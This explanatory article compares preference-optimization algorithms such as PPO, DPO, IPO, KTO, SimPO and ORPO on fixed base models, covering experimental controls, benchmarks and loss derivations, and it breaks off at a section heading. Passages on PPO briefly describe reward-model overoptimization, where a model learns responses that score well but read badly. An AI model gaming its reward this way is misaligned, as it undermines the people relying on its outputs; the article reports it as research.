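# Comparing preference-optimization algorithms on a fixed base model

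## The question and the training steps it concerns

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use it, after other training, to help turn a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests. An early and still common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI applied to its InstructGPT model in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed in 2023 and removed many of PPO's components. Researchers have since published dozens of alternatives, including Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), simple preference optimization (SimPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), usually claiming to improve on earlier methods.

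If several of these algorithms, given the same starting model and the same judgments, produced assistants that behave much alike, the choice among them would have mattered little. The training itself could still have mattered, since every algorithm might have had the same effect. The assistants' good behaviour could come from the text the model first learned from, the example responses it later imitated, the judgments, or something all the algorithms have in common. Separating these possible causes requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

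### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which knows a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of website metadata. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

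Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. It continues training the base model by next-token prediction on prompts paired with example responses, but only the response tokens count toward the loss. A fixed layout, the chat template, marks which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. InstructGPT was trained on roughly ten thousand examples at this step, and Tülu 3 on about a million. The result is an SFT checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. SFT gives the model responses to imitate but has no way to mark a response as one to avoid.

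Preference pairs supply that contrast. A pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person, another language model or an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen response follows the rule and opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow". The rejected one opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", and the same model wrote it when asked for the poem without the rule. "Chosen" means only better than the alternative, so both responses in a pair can be wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison. Some datasets begin as ratings instead. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection, contains scores for several responses to each prompt. A common recipe pairs the top scorer with a lower one picked at random, so two sets of pairs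 called UltraFeedback can differ.

Preference optimization trains the SFT checkpoint on the pairs to favour the kind of response that the judges marked as better. With PPO this happens in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model altered to output a single score, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The language model then writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so optimizing too hard for its score produces responses that score well but read badly. To limit this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, called the reference model, and add a KL penalty that grows as the new model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. A coefficient called beta sets the weight of the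 penalty, and a large beta keeps the model close to where it started.

DPO needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. Its loss function (the quantity that training minimises) is derived from the same objective that PPO optimises. SimPO and ORPO also remove the reference model, while KTO can train on single responses marked good or bad, such as with a user's thumbs up or down.

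These algorithms differ in where their training responses come from and in the kind of loss they use. Offline methods, such as DPO in its usual form, learn from responses collected beforehand, while online methods, such as PPO, learn from responses the model produces during training. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) centres its analysis on whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately.

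Leading developers now do much more than this. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that add long stages of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some that train several specialist models and combine their skills in a single model. The comparisons of algorithms mostly concern the simpler sequence of pretraining, SFT and one round of preference optimization, on models small enough for researchers to train many times.

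### What a controlled comparison holds fixed

Researchers can attribute a difference between two assistants to the algorithm only if everything else that matters was the same, including the starting checkpoint. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) ran SFT once on LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, and started PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO from the resulting checkpoint.

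The SFT data must match as well, which is difficult with ORPO because its original form has no separate SFT step. It adds the SFT loss to the preference loss and trains the base model on both at once, so it differs from DPO run after SFT in both the preference loss and how SFT is done. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO, and a similar method named ASFT, an explicit SFT stage and a beta parameter, so that all eight algorithms in their main comparison went through the same two steps.

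Every algorithm should then learn from the same preference pairs. This is straightforward for offline methods, which train on them directly. PPO uses the pairs only through the reward model and then learns from text it generates itself, so for PPO "the same data" can only mean that the reward model was trained on the same pairs.

The tuning budget is harder to equalise. Each algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) and beta. Some algorithms have more than others; *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists one in DPO's loss function and three in KTO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched at least six values of beta and four learning rates for every algorithm. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran twenty DPO variants on their published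 default settings, reasoning that practitioners do the same and that tuning each variant would multiply the number of runs. Both choices are defensible. An equal search estimates the best each algorithm can do, while defaults show what a user gets without tuning. An algorithm can do badly on its defaults just because its inventors chose them for another model or dataset.

Training also depends on a random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different models, so a comparison with one run per algorithm cannot separate the algorithm's effect from chance. Even several runs may not help if the software ignores the seed. Li found that the component that shuffled the training data always used its default seed, so many runs meant to differ were identical and the measured variation was zero. Li fixed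 the fault and retrained several of the algorithms at two model sizes.

How researchers report results from different seeds also matters. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of preference pairs made from weak models' responses, the researchers searched the same number of settings for each dataset, then trained their best configuration with five seeds and reported the best run, following the Tülu 3 team. Reporting the best run is sensible for a developer who wants the strongest possible model. In a comparison of algorithms, however, it favours whichever one had more tries, and an average reported with its variation is more informative.

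Finally, the evaluation has to use the same prompts, sampling settings and software. Scores vary even under a constant set-up. Lambert reports that repeated evaluations in the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 project had standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of its benchmarks, so a one-point lead is within the noise on some of them. Training software can also introduce differences. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AlignTune*, count interference from the underlying software libraries among the main obstacles to reproducible alignment research. To avoid such differences, Li wrote all the algorithms into one framework in which two offline runs differ only in the loss.

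Papers that introduce a new method seldom meet these conditions. As Li points out, each uses its own selection of base models, datasets and benchmarks, so results from different papers are not directly comparable. Within a paper, the new method also tends to get more care than its rivals. *ConfPO* (2025), which trains on selected tokens of each response, is typical. It retrained SimPO with the hyperparameters from SimPO's own paper and used ready-made models from the SimPO team for the other rivals. The paper disclosed this, and it saved a great deal of computing, but it meant that the methods were not all tuned with the same search over settings. Tuning every rival afresh is expensive, and researchers proposing a method have little to gain from a stronger rival.

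Outsiders cannot always repair the comparison afterwards either. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran five methods for making models more truthful. Its researchers wrote to the teams behind all five original papers about discrepancies between the papers and the released code, data or models, and one team had replied by the time of writing.

The simplest summary of a controlled comparison is the spread, which is the difference between the best and worst results when one factor varies and the others stay fixed. A three-point spread among algorithms means little without knowing how much other factors change the results. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reverses the design by fixing DPO and the training procedure and varying the preference dataset. To compare both factors in one experiment, researchers need a crossed design, which runs every algorithm with every dataset,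 or with every base model. A crossed design can also reveal an interaction, such as an algorithm helping with some datasets but not others, and it lets researchers calculate each factor's variance share, the fraction of the total variation in results associated with that factor.

### Base models and instruct checkpoints

Studies that refer to "the same base model" often start from a model that has already been trained beyond pretraining. Some researchers take a pretrained model and do the SFT themselves, as Janiak and colleagues did. Others start from an instruct checkpoint, the assistant that a developer releases after its own SFT and, in most cases, preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Li used the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training works inside a model, lists both kinds in one experiment,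 with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B alongside Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Li's reasons for starting from an instruct checkpoint are that most practitioners do so and that it separates the effect of the algorithm from the large change between a base model and an assistant. But anyone asking where good behaviour comes from needs to explain that large change. The developer may already have trained the instruct checkpoint with its own preference algorithm and data, which are often undisclosed. If four algorithms then give similar results, that may be because little was left for them to change. Methods that use a reference model normally use the instruct checkpoint, so training keeps the new assistants close to it. Such an experiment can still rank algorithms for people who will also start from an instruct checkpoint, but it cannot show how much of the good behaviour comes from pretraining and how much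 from the developer's later training.

### How the studies measure behaviour

Most measures of helpfulness use a language model as the judge. A strong model reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. An assistant's win rate is the share of prompts on which its response wins. This method is cheap and fast, but such judges have known biases, including that they tend to favour the first response, text in their own style, and longer responses. Janiak and colleagues chose a judge about ten times the size of the models it assessed, counted ties along with wins, and had expert annotators judge 1,920 question–response pairs by the same criteria. The annotators and the judge agreed on 98.4 percent of the safety judgments and 84.8 percent of the judgments about whether a refusal came with constructive guidance.

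AlpacaEval 2 applies this method to 805 instructions, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both to write the responses to beat and to judge the comparisons. A win rate of 50 percent means that the judge rates the assistant as highly as GPT-4 Turbo overall. Preference optimization tends to make responses longer, and a raw win rate can reward padding, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. A statistical model predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the assistant, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the instruction. The length-controlled rate is its prediction when the difference in length is zero. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, drawn from questions people asked chatbots on a public comparison site, and an older GPT-4 as the opponent, so scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

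GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems, with 1,319 in the test set, and is scored without a judge by checking whether the final number is right. Strict scoring accepts the number only in a prescribed format, while flexible scoring looks for it anywhere in the response, so an algorithm can raise the strict score just by teaching the model the format. Another risk is that the base model's pretraining data included the problems or near copies of them. Lambert calls this kind of contamination a substantial confounder in many early reinforcement-learning studies on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

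Measuring safety requires two error rates. Janiak and colleagues define the false acceptance rate as the share of harmful requests that the model answers with inappropriate or hazardous information, and the false rejection rate as the share of harmless requests that it declines. Other studies report an attack success rate, which also counts harmful requests that get through; *SafeEvo* uses a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, to determine which responses count. A refusal rate alone is ambiguous unless one knows which requests the model refused, and a model that refused every request would have a false acceptance rate of zero. Test sets such as XSTest check for excessive refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

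## How the algorithms are related in theory

PPO and DPO both aim at the same ideal model, so if both worked perfectly, they should score about the same on these measures. PPO approaches that model by trial and error, while DPO uses an algebraic description of it. KTO, SimPO, ORPO and identity preference optimization (IPO, from Google DeepMind) each change an assumption in the argument behind DPO.

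### The shared objective

Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's probability. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good the response is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the objective that earlier work had pursued with PPO:

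$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response.

People supply preferences, not rewards, so something has to connect the two. PPO's reward model and DPO both use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

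$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, a reward gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. To train a reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula.

### PPO

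With a trained reward model, one round of PPO runs as follows.

1. The model writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The training program subtracts $\beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from each score, so a response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model needs a higher score to compensate.
3. Another network, the value model, predicts the final score from each point in the response. Comparing the prediction with the outcome gives every token an advantage $A$, which is positive if the token led to a better result than predicted.
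4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, up to a limit. If $q$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the response, PPO maximises $\min\big(qA,\ \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$, where "clip" confines $q$ to the stated range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, there is no further gain from raising a good token's probability once it has gone up by 20 percent.
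5. The updated model writes new responses, and the next round begins.

Clipping limits each update relative to a recent version of the model, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures the total distance from the fixed starting model. PPO needs a lot of memory and compute because it holds four networks at once (the model, the reference model, the reward model and the value model) and generates text throughout training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) classifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with PPO as an online method. GRPO has no value model and computes each response's advantage by comparing its score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

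### Deriving DPO

DPO relies on the fact that the shared objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of an online course, works through the algebra line by line. Since the KL divergence is an average over the model's own responses, it can go inside the same average as the reward. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

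This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their total, the partition function

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

solves this, and the leftover term, $-\log Z(x)$, doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is

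$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The ideal model's odds of writing A rather than B are then about 58 times the reference model's when beta is 0.1, but 1.5 times when beta is 1.

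This formula alone doesn't give a training method, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. With $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, this leaves

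$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The quantity $s(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the log-ratio, is the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability. Let $h = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ be the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair. DPO puts the model in training in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and maximises the probability of the recorded choices, so its loss on one pair is

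$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

Each update raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is largest when the log-ratios put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks toward zero as the gap widens in the correct direction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

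### What IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO change

Many offline losses share DPO's structure. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* fits them into a template with two main choices, the baseline for a response's probability and the function applied to the gap between responses. DPO and IPO both use the reference model as the baseline but apply different functions to the gap.

**IPO** changes the assumption that Bradley-Terry's log-odds are the right way to turn a preference into a reward. On that scale, a 60 percent preference is worth 0.41, a 99 percent preference 4.6 and a unanimous one infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a unanimous preference then overwhelms any KL penalty, however large its coefficient. IPO maximises the preference probability itself, which can't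 exceed 1. In the formulation of *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the goal is to beat responses from a fixed opponent as often as possible, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^{2}$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while IPO's falls until $h$ reaches the target of $1/(2\tau)$ and then rises. The table shows the factor by which each method's ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B when A and B are the only responses and the dataset samples them equally often.

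| Share of people who prefer A | DPO, beta 0.1 | IPO, tau 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | about 1 million times | 20 times |
| 100% | no limit | 148 times |

The two coefficients are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how quickly each column grows. IPO's bounded scale also makes its ideal model depend on how the dataset's responses were sampled, as well as on the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the ideal model explicitly and finds this dependence. If the same people judged a different mix of responses, IPO's ideal model would be different. Under Bradley-Terry, DPO's ideal model does not depend on how the responses were sampled.

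**KTO** changes the assumption that feedback comes in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each response has a label, desirable or undesirable, and its own loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(s(y) - z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - s(y)))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

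The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, which the software estimates with little compute by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If training makes desirable responses more likely but also moves the model far from the reference, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the gain. After SFT on the same desirable responses, $z_0$ stays near zero, so it can be set to zero.

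To train KTO on preference pairs, researchers label every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, a simplification that Ethayarajh and colleagues call naive. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while KTO's gradient shrinks for any response with an extreme log-ratio. This protects KTO from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep it from learning hard examples that are labelled correctly.

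**SimPO** changes the assumption that a response's reward is its log-ratio to a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that nothing like this ratio is involved when the finished model writes text. After DPO training, they found, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO uses that average as the reward and requires the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

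$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Typical settings are 2 to 2.5 for beta and 0.5 to 1.5 for gamma, so SimPO's beta isn't comparable with DPO's, which is often 0.1. The loss has no KL penalty, explicit or implied. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model near its starting point, and they measured a low KL divergence.

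**ORPO** changes the assumption that preference optimization needs a separate SFT stage first. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model by SFT on chosen responses alone and saw the log-probability of the rejected responses rise as well. Their loss therefore adds a penalty to SFT:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

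$P(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so ORPO, like SimPO, adjusts for length. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for the paper's Mistral-7B model, so the preference term is a small addition to ordinary SFT.

DPO, IPO and KTO also agree closely early in training. At the first step, the model is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, and so is $z_0$. On a given pair, all three methods therefore change the model in the same direction, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one, weighting the two equally. Only the step size differs, with factors of $\beta/2$, $1/\tau$ and $\beta/4$ respectively, and the learning rate can largely make up for that. The three methods diverge later because their losses curve differently. SimPO and ORPO generally take a different direction from the start because both divide log-probabilities by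 response length.

### One pair under five losses

For example, a chosen response might have 50 tokens and a rejected one 100. After some training, the model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60, compared with −62 under the reference model, and the rejected response −110, compared with −108 under the reference.

For DPO, the log-ratios are +2 and −2, so $h$ is 4. With beta at 0.1, the margin is +0.4 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4)$, about 0.51. A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a 60 percent preference for the chosen response. If the dataset held many votes on this pair and 60 percent favoured that response, training on the pair would be nearly finished. With a single recorded vote, the loss would keep falling as $h$ grew.

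IPO uses the same $h$. With tau at 0.1, the target is 5, so the loss is $(4-5)^2 = 1$. The loss falls to zero at $h = 5$ and returns to 1 at $h = 6$, where the gradient update reduces $h$. For KTO, with beta at 0.1 and $z_0$ at zero, each response has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.2)$, or about 0.45.

SimPO ranks the pair the other way round because the chosen response has a lower average log-probability per token (−1.2) than the rejected one (−1.1). With beta at 2, the rewards are −2.4 and −2.2. Subtracting a gamma of 0.5 from their difference gives a margin of −0.7 and a loss of about 1.10. ORPO ranks the pair the same way as SimPO. The average token probabilities are 0.30 and 0.33, so the log of the odds ratio is −0.15 and the preference term is 0.77. At a weight of 0.1, this adds less than 0.08 to the SFT term of 1.2.

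| Algorithm | Loss at the reference model | Loss after training | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.51 | yes |
| IPO | 25 | 1 | yes, short of target |
| KTO | 0.50 per response | 0.45 per response | yes |
| SimPO | 1.18 | 1.10 | no |
| ORPO | 1.32 | 1.28 | no |

The losses in different rows are on different scales, but all of them fell. The algorithms differ in how much optimization remains for this pair. DPO's weight on the pair has dropped from its starting value, while SimPO's is still high.

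If both log-probabilities now drop by 5, to −65 and −115, the DPO and IPO losses stay the same because $h$ is still 4. SimPO's loss rises to 1.17 because the same drop lowers the shorter response's per-token log-probability more. With $z_0$ still at zero, KTO's loss on the chosen response rises to 0.57 and its loss on the rejected one falls to 0.33, so the total rises only from 0.900 to 0.906. The sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, so KTO's two losses sum to nearly a pairwise loss. Whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise should therefore matter little until the log-ratios grow large.

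### When PPO and DPO share an optimum

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, PPO's objective and DPO's loss have the same optimal model. The proof assumes exact optimization and unlimited data. In practice, the two methods produce the same model only if the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, the data cover the relevant responses, the model can represent the optimum, and training reaches it.

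Real preferences can violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. Raheja and Pochhi also note that pooled comparisons from people with different tastes don't reveal who holds which view. These problems affect both methods, since PPO's reward model is trained with the same formula.

Unanimous labels can lead PPO and DPO to different results. Even if 80 percent of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and many datasets have just one judgment per pair. Such labels imply an infinite reward gap between the two responses. DPO's loss then has no minimum at any finite $h$, so beta no longer determines where the model ends up. PPO is partly protected because its reward model underfits in practice and assigns finite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues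 argue that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. Stopping training early can restore some of it.

The third condition concerns what the model can represent. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), the two methods share a solution when both the reward model and the language model are expressive enough. Their solutions can differ when the reward is simple enough to learn but the ideal model is too complicated for the network. PPO with a correct reward model then searches for the best model the network can represent, while DPO searches for the one that best predicts the labels, which may differ.

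Researchers rarely train to the optimum. They usually stop after one or a few passes through the data, so two methods with the same optimum can produce different models. PPO applies its KL penalty to every batch of new responses. With DPO, as Lambert explains, the dataset and beta fix the eventual distance from the reference model in advance, and the loss doesn't measure that distance during training.

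Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose the further condition that the reference model must not be too strongly biased toward the rejected response. In the earlier case, where 60 percent of people prefer A and beta is 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of A by 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B as A, the ideal model still writes B more often. Yang and colleagues argue that PPO and DPO pursue different objectives in such cases, and that DPO can get stuck preferring the rejected response because its gradient weakens as the gap between the two responses closes.

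The ideal model can prefer the rejected response, but this doesn't by itself distinguish DPO from PPO. If the labels on a pair split 60 to 40, DPO's loss is lowest exactly at PPO's optimum, so both methods have the same defect. They differ when every label favors the same response. DPO then keeps raising the chosen response's likelihood relative to the rejected one, and whether it gets stuck depends on how much less likely the chosen response was at the start. If it was a hundred times less likely, the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.39 by the time the two are equally likely, so DPO is still learning quickly. If the initial disadvantage is 50 units of log-probability, which is plausible for long responses, the factor falls below 0.01 by that point.

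IPO has a similar limit. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order if the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen one by more than $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this means the reference model gives the rejected response more than 148 times the probability of the chosen one. All these methods leave some of the reference model's preferences in place, so the starting checkpoint affects the outcome even when training works as intended.

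### Coverage, and why online training can differ

The second condition, coverage, is the main theoretical reason to expect offline and online training to differ. A dataset covers a response if the process that produced the data had a reasonable chance of generating it. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three possible responses to show what can go wrong when coverage is incomplete.

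Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and never writes C, so the preference data compare only A and B. The ideal model writes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, while a second model writes A 6 percent of the time, B 4 percent and C 90 percent. Both models are 1.5 times as likely to write A as B, so DPO's loss is the same for both, even if C is gibberish. Under PPO, however, the second model would write C nine times out of ten during training and incur an enormous KL penalty each time.

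DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on responses in the dataset, whereas PPO compares them on responses the trained model currently generates. Song and colleagues use this difference to bound how far each method can fall short of the optimum. For DPO, the bound is proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the data and $C$ is the largest factor by which any possible model could make a response more likely than the reference model does. They call the requirement that $C$ be finite "global coverage". For PPO, the constant has to hold only for models within a certain KL distance of the reference model, which is at most $2R/\beta$ if the reward model's scores never exceed $R$ in absolute value.

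The result is less stark for real language models than for the three-response example. A language model gives every response some probability, however tiny, so $C is extremely large instead of infinite. PPO's constant can also be very large. PPO also relies on its reward model to score responses unlike any in the data, so new responses help only if those scores are sensible. An error can lead PPO to a bad response that scores well.

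DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response's probability can fall during training as long as the rejected one's falls faster. Lambert shows signs of this in a DPO run on a model with a billion parameters. Song and colleagues explain how this can be useful if the probability moves to a better response outside the dataset. Suppose the data show only that B beats A, and B lies halfway between A and C in the features the model uses. A model that starts with equal probabilities for all three and learns to prefer B to A by a factor of $e$ will also prefer C to B by that factor. The probabilities become 9 percent for A, 24 percent for B and 67 percent for C. Both responses in the data have become less likely, but if C is the best answer, the model has improved beyond its data. Whether this happens depends on how the model generalises, which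 the loss doesn't control.

Song and colleagues also tested the argument with a hybrid method that keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the model itself, which requires no new preference labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent, averaged over three seeds. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 28.4 to 30.7 percent. Unchecked drift from the reference model seems to explain part of DPO's weakness, at least on the first task.

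A test by Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggests that PPO's loss function isn't what distinguishes it. They trained with the clipped loss on stored responses, using a fixed reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. This matched DPO on six of seven models, but DPO was clearly better on the seventh, which had 30 billion parameters. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference optimization added almost nothing to SFT, so only the matches at 12 and 13 billion provide much evidence.

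### Where the algorithms should differ

In theory, the algorithms should give similar results when the preference pairs contain responses much like the model's own and training stays close to the reference model. DPO, IPO and KTO start by moving the model in the same direction, and under these conditions they can't diverge much afterward. PPO should also produce a similar model if its reward model is accurate. A low learning rate, a single pass through the data, or a starting checkpoint that already ranks most pairs correctly should shrink the differences further.

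Response length should affect SimPO and ORPO differently from the other algorithms. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, SimPO's division by length would only rescale beta from pair to pair, and its remaining differences from DPO would be its margin and its lack of a reference model. In datasets where chosen responses tend to be longer, DPO can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses through small increases spread over many tokens, while SimPO divides the total increase by the response's length. The trained assistants may then write answers of different lengths, which matters when the judge scores long answers higher.

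Drift from the reference model should matter more when labels are one-sided, beta is small or training makes repeated passes through the data. Under these conditions, DPO can keep moving away from the reference model, IPO stops at its target, and only the training settings limit how far SimPO moves. Having many wrong labels should harm KTO less than DPO, because KTO gives little weight to examples that are very implausible under the model.

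Offline and online methods should differ most when other models wrote the preference data. The pairs may then contain few responses that the trained model would write, and an offline method gets no feedback when the model starts to produce responses unlike those in the data. Raheja and Pochhi consider the choice between online and offline data perhaps the most important one in designing a method. However, none of these formulas gives the size of an effect in benchmark points. Lambert judges that the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, a claim that only experiments can test.

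## Comparisons of helpfulness on one base and one dataset

When researchers train offline algorithms on the same preference pairs and tune each one, most score about the same for helpfulness. Almost all of them improve on the SFT checkpoint by more than they differ from one another. The better-supported differences are that pairwise losses beat pointwise ones on some models and that training on newly written responses beats training on stored ones.

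### Eight offline losses under one recipe

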